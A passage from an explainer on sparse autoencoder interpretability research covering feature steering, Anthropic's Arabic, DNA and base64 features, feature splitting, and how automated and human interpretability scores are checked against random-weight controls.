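
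At around 100 times the maximum, the model produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. Pinning the toy feature at 150 shows how that could happen, since token 1 then gets a logit of 300 and would follow almost any text. Unlike the toy feature, which acts directly on the logits, the features in Claude 3 Sonnet act through half of the model's layers.

Researchers can avoid extreme values by copying a feature's activations from another prompt. Cunningham and colleagues did this with sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where an earlier sentence mentions Alice and Bob and the answer is Bob. They ran a second version of the text with Bob replaced by another name, saved the feature activations at each token, and put some of them into the original run:

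x + Σ_i (f_i′ − f_i) d_i

Here f_i′ is the activation from the second version, and the sum covers only the chosen features. They then measured how close the output came to the model's output on the second version. In Pythia-410M, bringing the two outputs close together took fewer SAE features, and smaller changes to the activations, than copying directions found by principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions along which data vary most. Each copied value occurs on real text, but the combination of values may be new to the model.

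### Necessity and sufficiency

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) tested whole SAEs on the same kind of sentence, using GPT-2 Small. They measured the difference between the logits of the right name and the wrong one.

To test whether an SAE's features are sufficient for the task, they replaced the activations with the reconstruction and checked how much of that difference remained. To test whether the features are necessary, they removed the reconstruction and kept the error:

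sufficiency: replace x with x̂

necessity: replace x with mean(x̂) + (x − x̂)

Replacing the features' contribution with its mean over many sentences of this kind keeps the activations at a typical level but removes what the features contribute about the particular sentence. If the model still does well in this necessity test, the error must contain much of the information it needs. Makelov and colleagues compared the drop in performance in this test with the drop from replacing x with its own mean, which removes all the information specific to the sentence.

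They ran these tests on SAEs trained on the task's sentences and on SAEs trained on general web text. As a benchmark, they built a dictionary by hand, averaging the activations for each name and each word order. The hand-built dictionary did best. The SAEs trained on the task's sentences did significantly worse but were still usable, and those trained on web text did worst.

Researchers can also use these tests to check interpretations of features. Makelov and colleagues gave each feature an F1 score, the harmonic mean of specificity and sensitivity, for how well a simple description such as a name or word order predicts when it fires. In the SAEs trained on the task, removing the features that scored below 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance, while removing those above 0.6 often destroyed much of it. The model's performance therefore depended mostly on the features with clear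 descriptions.

Changing the model's prediction in a chosen way was harder. With the hand-built dictionary, swapping one feature for another changed a name or word order, and the model made the intended prediction more than 80% of the time. With the SAEs trained on web text, a noticeable effect often required changing 32 or more features, and some edits replaced almost the entire reconstruction.

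As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on the task with directions fixed at random, and these could steer the answer about as well as the SAEs trained on web text. Changing a model's output by editing dozens of features is therefore weak evidence that the features mean anything. However, the researchers didn't tune their SAEs exhaustively, and they studied one task in one small model, so better SAEs might do considerably more with fewer edits.

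## What do Anthropic's visualisations show about particular features?

Bricken and colleagues studied four features from the A/1 dictionary in much more detail than the others on Anthropic's 2023 pages. The four respond to Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew script and base64. The researchers say they cherry-picked these features because they were easy to analyse. A short program can recognise each of these kinds of text from its characters, whereas a program that recognises text about fantasy games would be much harder to write. The researchers could therefore check their interpretations of the four features on millions of tokens.

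### Scoring text for Arabic script

Feature A/1/3450 fires on text in Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which share a script. To test this interpretation, Bricken and colleagues gave each token a score, which they call a proxy, for how strongly it indicates Arabic script:

score = ln [ P(s | Arabic) / P(s) ]

Here s is a string of tokens ending at the token being scored. P(s | Arabic) is the probability of that string in Arabic-script text, and P(s) is its probability in the whole dataset. A positive score means that the string is more common in Arabic script than in the dataset overall. The researchers chose a logarithm because a feature adds to the logits, which are on a logarithmic scale, so training should favour features whose activations track this kind of score.

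Estimating P(s | Arabic) directly would require a model of Arabic. Bayes' rule avoids this, because it makes the ratio equal to P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic). The program then only has to judge whether the string is in Arabic script. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, keeps Arabic characters in their own blocks of numbers. If every character in the string comes from those blocks, the program sets P(Arabic | s) to 1, and otherwise to 10⁻¹⁰. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so with P(Arabic) at 0.0013 the scores are

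only Arabic characters: ln(1 / 0.0013) ≈ 6.6

any other character: ln(10⁻¹⁰ / 0.0013) ≈ −16.4

Some tokens are only part of a letter. Computers store the letter ث as two bytes, \xd8 and \xab, and the model's tokeniser turns each byte into a token. On its own, \xab could also belong to a character from another script, so the program scores a single fragment like this using the share of its occurrences that are in Arabic script. If that share were 2%, the score would be ln(0.02 / 0.0013), or about 2.7. The program tries strings of different lengths and keeps the highest score, so an \xab straight after \xd8 gets the full 6.6.

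### Where the Arabic feature fires

Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens on which feature A/1/3450 is active, about 600 times its share of the training data. The percentage rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. Even 25% is nearly 200 times the script's share of the training data, so the weakest activations are far from random, although most are on tokens not classified as Arabic. Some of these tokens may still come from Arabic passages, because the proxy used to identify Arabic script gives a negative score to any string containing a space or punctuation mark.

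A/1/3450 also misses some Arabic. In one set of random examples, it did not fire on five instances of the prefix "ال" ("al-", meaning "the"), but another feature, A/1/3134, fired in exactly those places. When the tokeniser splits a letter into multiple tokens, a third feature, A/1/3399, fires on the first token and A/1/3450 fires on the last. Someone who looked at A/1/3450 alone would underestimate how well the dictionary covers Arabic.

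Bricken and colleagues summarise both kinds of error, firing on other text and staying inactive on Arabic, with the correlation between the feature's activation and the proxy, thresholded at zero. Either error lowers the correlation, which is 0.74 over 40 million tokens. For two rare signals that are either on or off, the correlation is roughly the square root of the product of specificity and sensitivity. A correlation of 0.74 and a specificity of 81% would then mean that the feature fires on about 68% of Arabic tokens. This is only a rough estimate because activations also vary in strength.

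### What the Arabic feature does to the output

The few tokens with high logit weights for this feature are Arabic characters and fragments of them, especially the bytes \xd8 and \xd9, which begin most letters in the basic Arabic block. The feature fires at the end of a letter and promotes the bytes that can begin the next one, so its inputs and outputs are consistent even at the byte level.

Ablation on real text confirms the logit weights. In one short passage, the feature was active on every token. Setting it to zero made every token in Arabic script less likely and the full stop more likely. The feature lowers the full stop's probability because it raises the probability of competing Arabic tokens. Bricken and colleagues found the same pattern, with smaller effects, in examples where the feature was about half as active. The only tokens the feature made less likely were punctuation marks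 that other scripts also use.

For the pinning test, Anthropic's researchers chose the prompt "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", which has nothing to do with Arabic and which even a one-layer model can be expected to continue by counting. They then held A/1/3450 at its maximum observed value and sampled from the model again. With the feature activated, the model writes Arabic text, according to BestHub's *How Sparse Autoencoders Uncover Monosemantic Features in Large Language Models*, a summary of the research. This worked within the feature's normal range, whereas most of the features that Templeton and colleagues later pinned in Claude 3 Sonnet had to be set outside theirs.

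### Is the Arabic feature just a neuron?

Some language models have individual neurons with a fairly clear meaning, so an SAE might only have rediscovered one of them. To check, Bricken and colleagues first looked at the 20 strongest examples for each of the model's 512 neurons. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its examples. One of its 20 was in Arabic, 18 were in English and one was in Cyrillic script.

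They also looked at the feature's direction, which has one coefficient for each of the 512 neurons. Twenty-seven of these coefficients are at least 0.1 in magnitude, whereas a feature that matched a single neuron would have one coefficient of 1 and the rest 0. The feature's three largest coefficients in magnitude are negative, so it lowers the reconstructed activations of those three neurons when it is active.

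Still, the effects of many neurons might cancel so that the feature fires at the same time as one particular neuron. To rule this out, the researchers searched for the neuron whose activations correlate most with the feature's. They trusted this search more than a comparison of coefficients, which had missed a similar neuron in a few earlier experiments, perhaps because neurons work on different scales. The closest match, A/neurons/489, responds to a mixture of languages other than English, and Arabic is only a small part of what activates it. Many of the tokens it promotes most are Russian or Korean. This mixture makes sense under superposition, because a passage is rarely in two of these languages at once, so the model can use the same neuron for several of them with little risk of confusion.

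Most features in another one-layer model are spread over many neurons too. In the comment published with the paper, Neel Nanda reports that about 4% of the feature directions are each explained well by a single neuron, another 4% are each explained by two to ten neurons, and the other 92% are dense.

### The same feature in a second transformer

Bricken and colleagues tested whether A/1/3450 recurs in their second transformer, B, by searching a dictionary from B for the feature whose activations correlate most with it. The best match, B/1/1334, has a correlation of 0.91 over about 41 million tokens. It also responds to Arabic script, and at activations between 0 and 1 it is more specific than A/1/3450.

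The two features' logit weights correlate at only 0.23, mostly because of interference. On a scatter plot with one axis for each model, tokens unrelated to Arabic form a shapeless cloud around the origin, while the Arabic tokens cluster where both weights are high.

The match is not unusual for A/1, whose median feature has a correlation of 0.72 with its closest counterpart in B, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Features have an advantage, since each has 4,096 candidates to match instead of 512. But both transformers learned from the same text, so matching activations might reflect that text more than what the models do with it. Bricken and colleagues call this kind of matching the most minimal kind of universality. Features that resemble findings in other models are better evidence. For example, Anthropic had already found neurons for base64, hexadecimal numbers and text in capitals in one-layer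 models with a different activation function, and the smallest dictionary, A/0, has a feature for each.

In a deeper model, a feature for Arabic may have a much more mixed list of output tokens. Neuronpedia lists one at layer 7 of Gemma 2 2B with an automatically generated label that mentions Arabic text, place names and identifiers. The token it promotes most is an Arabic word, with a logit weight of 1.18, but only one other token in the top ten is in Arabic script. Several of the rest are pieces of program code, such as "FetchType" and "]++;". Two of the ten tokens it suppresses most are also Arabic. The label may be wrong, but the lists could also look like this if the feature works mainly through later layers.

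### What DNA and Hebrew add

Bricken and colleagues ran the same tests on the other three features:

| Feature | Correlation with proxy | Most correlated neuron | Counterpart in B | Correlation with counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script, A/1/3450 | 0.74 | A/neurons/489 | B/1/1334 | 0.91 |
| DNA, A/1/2937 | 0.80 | A/neurons/67 | B/1/3680 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script, A/1/416 | 0.55 | A/neurons/489 | B/1/1901 | 0.92 |
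| Base64, A/1/2357 | 0.38 | A/neurons/470 | B/1/2165 | 0.85 |

The first column varies much more than the last, partly because a proxy can misclassify text, as happens with the DNA feature.

The DNA proxy treats a sequence as a random string of the letters A, T, C and G, each with a probability of 1/4, so a three-letter string has a probability of 1/64 under the DNA hypothesis. If the token "CAT" made up one in 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, its score would be ln(100,000 / 64), or about 7.4, and the word "CAT" in an ordinary sentence written in capitals would count as DNA. Bricken and colleagues therefore applied the proxy only to groups of at least two tokens.

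They then compared the feature with the proxy on random examples at four levels of activation. In all but two disagreements, the feature indicated a real DNA sequence that the proxy had missed. The proxy misses "TGG AGT", for instance, because of the space. The feature also fires on the punctuation that follows 5 in "5'-TCT", a standard way to mark one end of a DNA strand. That punctuation isn't DNA, but DNA should come next, and ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting that DNA.

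In the opposite kind of disagreement, the proxy flagged a sequence one token before the feature fired. The feature may not fire on the first few tokens of a sequence, when there is little evidence that the text is DNA. By the end of a long sequence, it is the only active feature. The tokens it promotes most are all combinations of bases, such as "AGT" and "GCC".

The Hebrew feature is the clearest example of a feature that is hard to find by looking at individual neurons. None of the 512 neurons had any text from the main Hebrew block among its top examples. The most correlated neuron is A/neurons/489, which is also the closest neuron to the Arabic feature, but its correlation with the Hebrew feature is only 0.1. Someone who studied that neuron would find a mixture of languages and could not separate the two scripts, while the SAE has a different feature for each.

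The proxy's limitations also partly explain why the Hebrew feature, A/1/416, has a correlation of only 0.55 with it. Most Hebrew letters begin with the byte \xd7, and a separate feature, A/1/1016, fires on that byte and predicts the byte that completes the letter. The proxy counts both bytes as Hebrew, which lowers the correlation because A/1/416 doesn't fire on the first one. Some of the strongest activations of A/1/416 are on spaces and punctuation, which the proxy doesn't count as Hebrew. But the feature also fires weakly on other scripts, and those activations are genuine errors.

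### Three features for base64

The 64 characters of base64 are the uppercase and lowercase letters, the ten digits, "+" and "/". The proxy models a base64 string as a random sequence of these characters. This is too broad because it also covers hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature in A/1. Bricken and colleagues think this is the main reason the correlation is only 0.38.

The logit weights of the base64 feature, A/1/2357, are less sharply divided than those of the Arabic feature. Arabic characters almost always appear in Arabic text, but a token such as "fr" occurs both in base64 and as an abbreviation for French. The model may already give "fr" a reasonable probability, so it makes sense for the feature to raise its logit less than that of a token that rarely occurs outside base64.

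In A/0, the dictionary with 512 features, a single feature, A/0/45, seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. In A/1, which has 4,096 features, three features split these tokens. A/1/2357 fires mostly on letters and A/1/2364 mostly on digits, but the activations of A/1/1544 followed no obvious rule.

The inputs that activate the letter and digit features don't alone explain why the model would treat letters and digits differently. In random base64 data, the next character has a 10 in 64 chance of being a digit, whatever came before. The researchers compared the two features' logit weights and found that both features promote almost the same tokens, except that the digit feature gives much lower weights to digits.

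They traced this difference to the tokeniser, which joins neighbouring digits into one token. It would split "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp", never into "Bq", "8", "9" and "mp". If the current token is "8", the next one can't be "9", because the two would have formed one token. A model can therefore improve its predictions by ruling out digits after a digit, even when the characters are completely random. The logit weights revealed this rule of the tokeniser, which a list of activating examples would not have shown directly.

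The clue to the third feature was its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which encodes six spaces. Base64 takes three bytes at a time, divides their 24 bits into four groups of six, and writes each group as one character. A space is the byte 00100000, so three spaces become

001000 000010 000000 100000

These are the numbers 8, 2, 0 and 32, which are I, C, A and g in base64. The token consists of two such groups. This suggested that A/1/1544 might respond to base64 that encodes ordinary text in ASCII, a standard character set for English text and code.

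To test the idea, Bricken and colleagues decoded the top examples of all three features. An excerpt may start partway through a group of four base64 characters, so they chose the substring of each that decoded into the most printable ASCII characters. Only the top examples for A/1/1544 contained substrings that decoded into ASCII text. Choosing the best substring makes accidental matches more likely, but long ones should still be rare. Of the 256 possible bytes, 95 are printable ASCII, so a random group of four base64 characters has about a 5% chance of decoding into three printable characters. For three groups in a row, the chance is about one in 7,500.

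Base64 that encodes printable ASCII text also has regularities that a model could use to predict it more accurately without decoding it. For example, every printable ASCII byte is between 32 and 126, so the first character in each group of four must be a capital letter from I to Z or a lowercase letter from a to f.

### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues use the term "feature splitting" for this division of one feature into several. A/1 has three base64 features, and A/2, which has 16,384 features in total, has many more. The related features have similar directions, and the researchers think this is mainly because they have similar effects on the output. The letter and digit features, for example, promote nearly the same tokens, so they need to produce nearly the same neuron activations.

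Merging such features adds little reconstruction error. Suppose two features have directions of length one with a cosine similarity of 0.9, and only one is active at a time. If the SAE replaces both with a single feature whose direction is halfway between them, the reconstruction misses (1 − 0.9)/2, or 5%, of the squared length of each. An SAE with few hidden units can reduce its error more by using the second unit for something else, while a larger SAE has enough units to represent both features separately.

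Some features in small dictionaries that at first looked like mistakes are several features merged into one. Small dictionaries contain many features that fire on every instance of one token, such as " P" at the start of a word. These looked like mistakes because the model has no obvious need for the MLP to learn which tokens tend to follow " P", and could do so without it. Larger dictionaries contain several features for " P" in different contexts, each with its own effect on the output. The apostrophe features that Cunningham and colleagues found in Pythia-70M show a similar division within one dictionary.

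Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would find an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries find summaries of that set. If so, choosing the wrong number of features would do little harm. Anthropic describes dictionary size as controlling the resolution at which features appear. The researchers also linked features across dictionaries by the similarity of their activations, and found that features can merge as well as split from one size to the next, so they don't form a strict tree. They allow that some features may be continuous families with no correct number of parts.

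### A feature for what follows "the"

The feature A/0/341 fires most strongly on the word "the" in mathematical writing. It isn't obvious from these inputs why a model with 512 neurons would need a detector for such a common word in one particular setting. The feature also fires on "this" and on adjectives such as "special", which don't fit the description of a detector for "the".

The feature is easier to explain by the tokens it promotes. These include nouns such as "denominator" and adjectives such as "latter", so the feature predicts the rest of a noun phrase in mathematical text. Such a phrase can continue after "the", "this" or "special". Bricken and colleagues argue that every feature in the one-layer model can be described both by the text it responds to and by the tokens it promotes. The second description suits their model especially well because the model has only one MLP, so no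 later MLP processes its output.

As the dictionary grows, this feature splits by subject, and its predictions become more specific. Three of the resulting features in A/2 promote these words after "the":

| Feature | Subject | Words it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| A/2/15021 | Machine learning | dataset, classifier |
| A/2/4878 | Abstract algebra and topology | quotient, subgroup |
| A/2/2609 | Gravitation and field theory | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

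Other features distinguish "the" from "a", since slightly different sets of nouns follow each. One larger dictionary, A/4, has more than a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in some context.

Bricken and colleagues had not expected to find so many features for a word in a particular context, such as "the" in physics text. A model would need fewer features if it had one for "the" and another for physics, and used both together. The model might already work this way, with the SAE merging the two features because, as in feature absorption, the sparsity penalty favours one combined feature over two. If so, better SAEs would recover the separate features.

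The researchers think it more likely that the model treats some of these combinations as units. Separate features can only add their effects on the logits, so a physics feature would have to raise the logit of "Lagrangian" by the same amount after "the" as after "of" or "quickly", though the word is far more likely after "the". Combined features can raise it by different amounts after different words, which gives sharper predictions. This is an argument about what would help the model, and the researchers expect it to hold only "to some extent".

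Looking at the output can also help explain a feature with a more obvious subject. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes feature 2663, whose top examples all use the word "God". The strongest is a sentence from the ancient historian Josephus. These examples suggest a feature for religion, but the tokens it promotes include "bless", "forbid", "damn" and "-zilla". Promoting "-zilla" makes sense only if the feature also helps to predict the rest of "Godzilla". The post suggests that a larger dictionary might have separate features for the deity and the monster, as happened with "the".

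### Loops through the generated text

Each token a model writes becomes part of its input, so a feature that promotes a token can cause other features to fire at the next step. In the simplest case, the feature reactivates itself. For example, A/0/45 fires on base64 and raises the logits of tokens such as "Qg" and "zA". If the model writes one of them, the feature fires again, and the model is likely to continue the string.

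Variable names in capitals, such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, involve two features. A/0/207 fires on text in capitals and A/0/358 on underscores. The name grows as follows:

1. The model reads "ARRAY", A/0/207 fires, and the underscore becomes more likely.
2. The model writes the underscore, A/0/358 fires, and text in capitals becomes more likely.
3. The model writes "MAX", and A/0/207 fires again.

Bricken and colleagues compare these loops to finite state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states. They distinguish the loops from circuits, in which one part of a network acts on another directly. In these loops, the features are connected only through the tokens the model writes. If the model writes a space instead of an underscore, A/0/358 doesn't fire and the loop may end. The features work together because the model learned to predict existing text, where variable names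 alternate between words and underscores. They didn't adapt to each other during training, though the researchers speculate that features might do so in a model trained by reinforcement learning on text it generates itself.

Features form similar loops in scripts whose characters take more than one token. In Tamil, the first token of a character identifies a block of the script and the second identifies the character within it, so one feature fires on the first token and another on the second. Chinese is less regular because many common characters are single tokens. After a single-token character or the last token of a split one, the next token can be a whole character or the first part of one. The same prediction therefore suits both cases, and one feature fires in both. Another feature fires on the first part of a split character and predicts the rest.

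Longer chains describe the text less completely. Four features of A/0 can account for simple HTML made up of an opening tag, a line break, indentation and another tag, but not for what follows "href", which introduces a link and leads to a more complicated state. In large dictionaries such as A/4, Bricken and colleagues found a sequence of features that seems to reproduce part of "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", a phrase from common software licences. Each step of the phrase activates a feature that promotes the next step. The researchers were surprised to find something so narrow in a model with 512 neurons, and they expect the mechanism to be noisy because so many other features share those neurons.

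## How interpretable is the typical feature, and how is that scored?

Bricken and colleagues chose the Arabic, DNA, Hebrew and base64 features because they were easy to analyse, so their clear meanings are weak evidence of how interpretable the other features in A/1 are. To judge the typical feature, they had a person rate how interpretable features were and had a language model try to predict, in separate tests, the features' activations and the tokens they promote.

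### A human rater

Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, rated a random set of features and neurons without knowing which were which. For each one, Jermyn formed an interpretation from the tokens it promoted most and from examples at every activation level, then answered five questions:

| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident is the rater in the interpretation? | 0 to 3 |
| How well do the most active tokens fit it? | 0 to 5 |
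| How well do the promoted tokens fit it? | 0 to 3 |
| If some promoted tokens don't fit, is there a gap in size between their weights and those of the tokens that do? | 0 or 1 |
| How specific is the interpretation? | 0 to 3 |

The fourth question applies only when some of the promoted tokens don't fit, so the maximum score is 14, not 15. It lets a feature recover a point lost to interference if the tokens that don't fit have clearly different weights. A feature with no sensible effect on the output can score at most 11.

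Jermyn scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neuron intervals, so Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about the typical neuron. Bricken and colleagues considered features with scores above 8 quite interpretable, though they called this threshold very subjective. An interval cannot score 12 on inputs alone, so at least half of the feature intervals received points for their effects on the output.

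The interpretations fitted intervals of stronger activation better than weaker ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a feature may point in a slightly different direction from the ideal one. It would then fire weakly on unrelated inputs, as the toy feature did when it activated at 0.72 on an input that contained only another feature.

The main weakness of this test is its single rater. The annotators in the BERT study varied widely in how many patterns they found, so a second rater might have given quite different scores.

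### Predicting activations from an explanation

Rating features by hand is slow, so Bricken and colleagues also used automated interpretability, in which a language model writes and scores the explanations. They adapted a method that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had published earlier in 2023 for neurons. It works as follows:

1. Claude 2 reads 49 short excerpts in which each token has an activation, rounded to a whole number from 0 to 9. Ten excerpts come from the feature's top interval, 24 from weaker intervals and five from random text. The other ten show the feature's strongest tokens in different contexts. Claude also sees the tokens whose logits the feature raises and lowers most.
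2. Claude writes a short explanation of the feature.
3. In a new conversation, Claude receives only the explanation and 60 new excerpts of nine tokens each. It predicts an activation for all 540 tokens.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The researchers scored Claude's predictions of a feature's activations with Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings instead of the numbers themselves. If the real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 3, 8 and 5, then predictions of 0, 0, 6, 9 and 7 get a perfect score because they put the tokens in the right order. If Claude predicted the same value for every token, the correlation was undefined and the researchers recorded a zero.

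The choice of excerpts affects what the score measures. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 would probably be inactive on all 540 tokens of random text, so there would be nothing to predict. Bills and colleagues mixed random text with top-activating examples, which for a sparse feature mainly tests whether the explanation can separate very strong activations from zero. Bricken and colleagues took half of their 60 excerpts from across the feature's activation range. Another 20 showed its strongest tokens in other contexts, so an explanation that mentioned only the word "the" would score poorly if the feature fired on "the" only in texts about machine learning.

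They also tried weighting the excerpts by how common each kind is in real text. This put almost all the weight on random excerpts, where features hardly ever fire. An explanation could then score well by predicting zero nearly everywhere, and a few false alarms were enough to give a good explanation a low score. Many features scored close to zero under this weighting.

Without it, Claude predicted feature activations significantly better than neuron activations. One flaw in the procedure was that Claude failed to mark where its explanation began for 13% of features. Its full reasoning then went into the next step and could include more of the specific words that activate the feature. But this happened more often for neurons (19%), and it made no significant difference to the scores.

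### Predicting the promoted tokens

The third test uses the same explanations to predict the feature's effect on the output. Claude reads an explanation and judges whether each of 100 tokens could plausibly come next after the feature fires. Half the tokens are random, and the other half have roughly the 10th to 60th highest logit weights, because Claude had already seen the top ten when it wrote the explanation.

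Claude's accuracy averaged 74% for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. An accuracy of 74% could mean that Claude accepted 58% of the promoted tokens and rejected 90% of the random ones, since (58 + 90)/2 = 74.

The test can underrate a feature that promotes very few tokens. For the journal-citation feature A/1/3949, the tokens ranked 10th to 60th are probably all interference, so even a perfect explanation would score about 50%.

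The score can also overrate an explanation of a feature's inputs. Claude was given the ten most promoted tokens in the first step, so it could describe them in its explanation and then pick out similar tokens further down the list. A high score therefore doesn't prove that someone who knew only which text activates a feature could predict its effect on the output.

### The scores of a shuffled model

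Bricken and colleagues repeated all three tests on features from their control transformer with shuffled weights. On the automated activation test, these features had a higher median score than the trained model's features.

SAE features from a model with shuffled weights can score well on interpretability because many of them fire on a single token. A token has the same embedding wherever it appears, and even shuffled weights turn similar inputs into similar activations, so an SAE can learn to detect that token. If a feature fires only on "span", the explanation "the token 'span'" is enough to predict every activation. Activations are much harder to predict from a broader explanation such as "mathematical writing".

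The researchers called a feature single-token if the same token had the highest activation in all 20 of its top examples. Such features were less common in the trained model than in the shuffled one, and the trained model's often responded to other tokens at weaker activations. Among the remaining features, the trained model's scored higher than the shuffled model's, which scored about as badly as neurons.

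The logit test gave the opposite result from the activation test. The median accuracy was 74% for features of the trained model, 53% for neurons and 50% for features of the shuffled model. Bricken and colleagues point out that random output weights were bound to score at chance. Regularities in the text alone were enough for a high score on the activation test, but they do not help on the logit test. Human ratings were also higher for the trained model, partly because the rubric includes logits, for which features of the shuffled model scored zero.

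Researchers therefore need to back up a high score on an input test with evidence from the output or a comparison with an untrained model.

### Cheaper scores

Most later studies replace the predicted activations with simpler questions. Paulo and colleagues published several such tests in 2025, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, use three of them:

| Score | Task |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | A language model sees texts with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature |
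| Detection | A language model judges whether a text activates the feature at all |
| Embedding | A smaller model turns the explanation and the texts into vectors, and the score measures whether activating texts are closer to the explanation than other texts are |

For Anthropic's 60 excerpts, detection would require 60 yes-or-no answers instead of 540 numbers. Embedding scores don't require a language model to answer questions. According to Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fuzzing scores correlate with scores from the original method, which uses more compute.

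Fuzzing and detection use simpler questions, but they also miss more errors. They test only whether a feature fires, not how strongly, and tests of that kind missed most of the wrong explanations in Zhang and Wang's experiment. Explanations that are too broad can also score well. Suppose a feature fires only on loops in Python, the explanation is "Python code", and a detection test uses 50 activating texts and 50 random ones. If one random text contains Python without a loop and the rest contain no Python, the explanation gives the right answer for 99 of the 100 texts.

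### Transformers with random weights

Anthropic's shuffled model had one layer. Heap and colleagues ran a similar check on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of five versions of each model:

- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
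- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- a control that keeps the trained weights but gives each token a new random embedding every time it appears

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations of 100 random features and took the fuzzing test. The score was the probability that the model would rank a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

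For the largest model, the trained version and the three random versions had overlapping scores, and only the control scored near chance. The random versions scored lower than the trained version in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The difference between the control and the others suggests that scoring above chance depends on a consistent embedding for each token, which a model has before training.

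For example, one feature of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model has as its three strongest examples texts about coaches at a tennis club, simulators for medical training and a brand of running shoes. The feature fires on the word "trainers" in all three, though the word's meaning differs.

Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature's activations are spread over different tokens. If q_k is the share of the total activation in a feature's top examples that falls on token k, the spread is

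H = −Σ_k q_k ln q_k

The entropy H of a feature's activation across tokens is 0 if all the activation is on one token and about 2.1 if it is divided equally among eight. H rose from early layers to later ones in the trained model, but in the random models it tended to be lower and did not rise with depth. In the random models, features that responded to more tokens scored worse on fuzzing. Some features of the trained model responded to many tokens and still had accurate explanations. These are the best candidates for something the model has learned, but an average score does not show which features they are.

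In Anthropic's 2023 control, automated scores separated the trained model from the shuffled one on the logit test but not on the activation test, where the shuffled model's features had the higher median score. Heap and colleagues cite this control as a case where automated scores separated trained from random models, which is true only of the logit test.

Heap and colleagues describe some contrary evidence from a study of chess models, in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in a trained transformer than in a random one. They argue that language is a special case because a rare word usually marks a rare concept, so an SAE can find sparse and meaningful features in the text itself. In chess, a useful idea such as a knight attacking two pieces at once need not be rare or correspond to any single move. They also say that their results don't show that SAEs fail to find learned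 features in trained models.

### SAEs with random parts

Another control keeps the trained language model and makes parts of the SAE random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained three restricted versions of SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In the first, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, called "soft-frozen", the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. In the third, the encoder rows stayed random, and the SAE could learn only the feature directions and activation thresholds.

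GPT-4o mini wrote a description of each of 200 features from up to 15 top examples, then judged which of 100 new texts, half of which did activate the feature, would activate it. The interpretability score is the accuracy of these judgments. With one popular SAE design, the average was 0.90 for the ordinary SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one (the paper's abstract gives 0.87).

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the test uses only a feature's activations, which the encoder calculates, and the soft-frozen SAE could train its encoder freely. Its directions could also change more than the required similarity of 0.8 to their random starting values suggests. Let u be a direction's starting value and t the direction that an ordinary SAE would have learned, both with unit length. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, u and t are almost always nearly perpendicular.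 The direction 0.8u + 0.6t then satisfies the restriction and still has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with t.

Fixing the encoder at random values is a harsher test, because it sets in advance which inputs each feature responds to. Only about 30% of features in that version scored above 0.7. The SAE was therefore not mostly interpretable, but some features had convincing explanations, such as one for words that express kindness.

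The soft-frozen result is more worrying for anyone who wants to connect a feature's inputs to its outputs, because holding the directions close to random values barely lowered the score on a test of inputs.

Tests that change the model's output did not clearly separate them either. In one, an algorithm chose which feature values to copy from a token such as "Tokyo" to a token such as "Paris". A successful edit made the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people speak there. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.72, though the version with fully fixed directions scored only 0.57 to 0.62. This test edits many features together, so it has the same weakness Makelov and colleagues found when SAEs with random directions could steer a model's answers.

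Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some directions were much more common than others, four SAE designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, nearly all common ones, while the fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features. They present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and recommend requiring new designs to beat the versions with random parts by a clear margin.

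### What experts find when they check the explanations

A low score can mean that the explanation is bad or that the feature has no clear meaning. DECODE, an interface that Kim and colleagues presented in November 2026, is meant to help researchers tell these two cases apart. They tried it on all 16,384 features of an SAE for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Each feature came with 20 examples from four activation levels, explanations by three language models, and three scores for each explanation.

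Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours sorting some of the features into five categories by hand. A classifier trained on their labels sorted the rest.

| Category | Meaning | Features, by researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The explanations match the examples | 7,319 to 8,403 |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | 7,123 to 7,613 |
| Missed syntax | The explanations overlook a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | 70 to 1,187 |
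| Missed context | The explanations overlook a shared topic or tone | 243 to 731 |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 18 to 57 |

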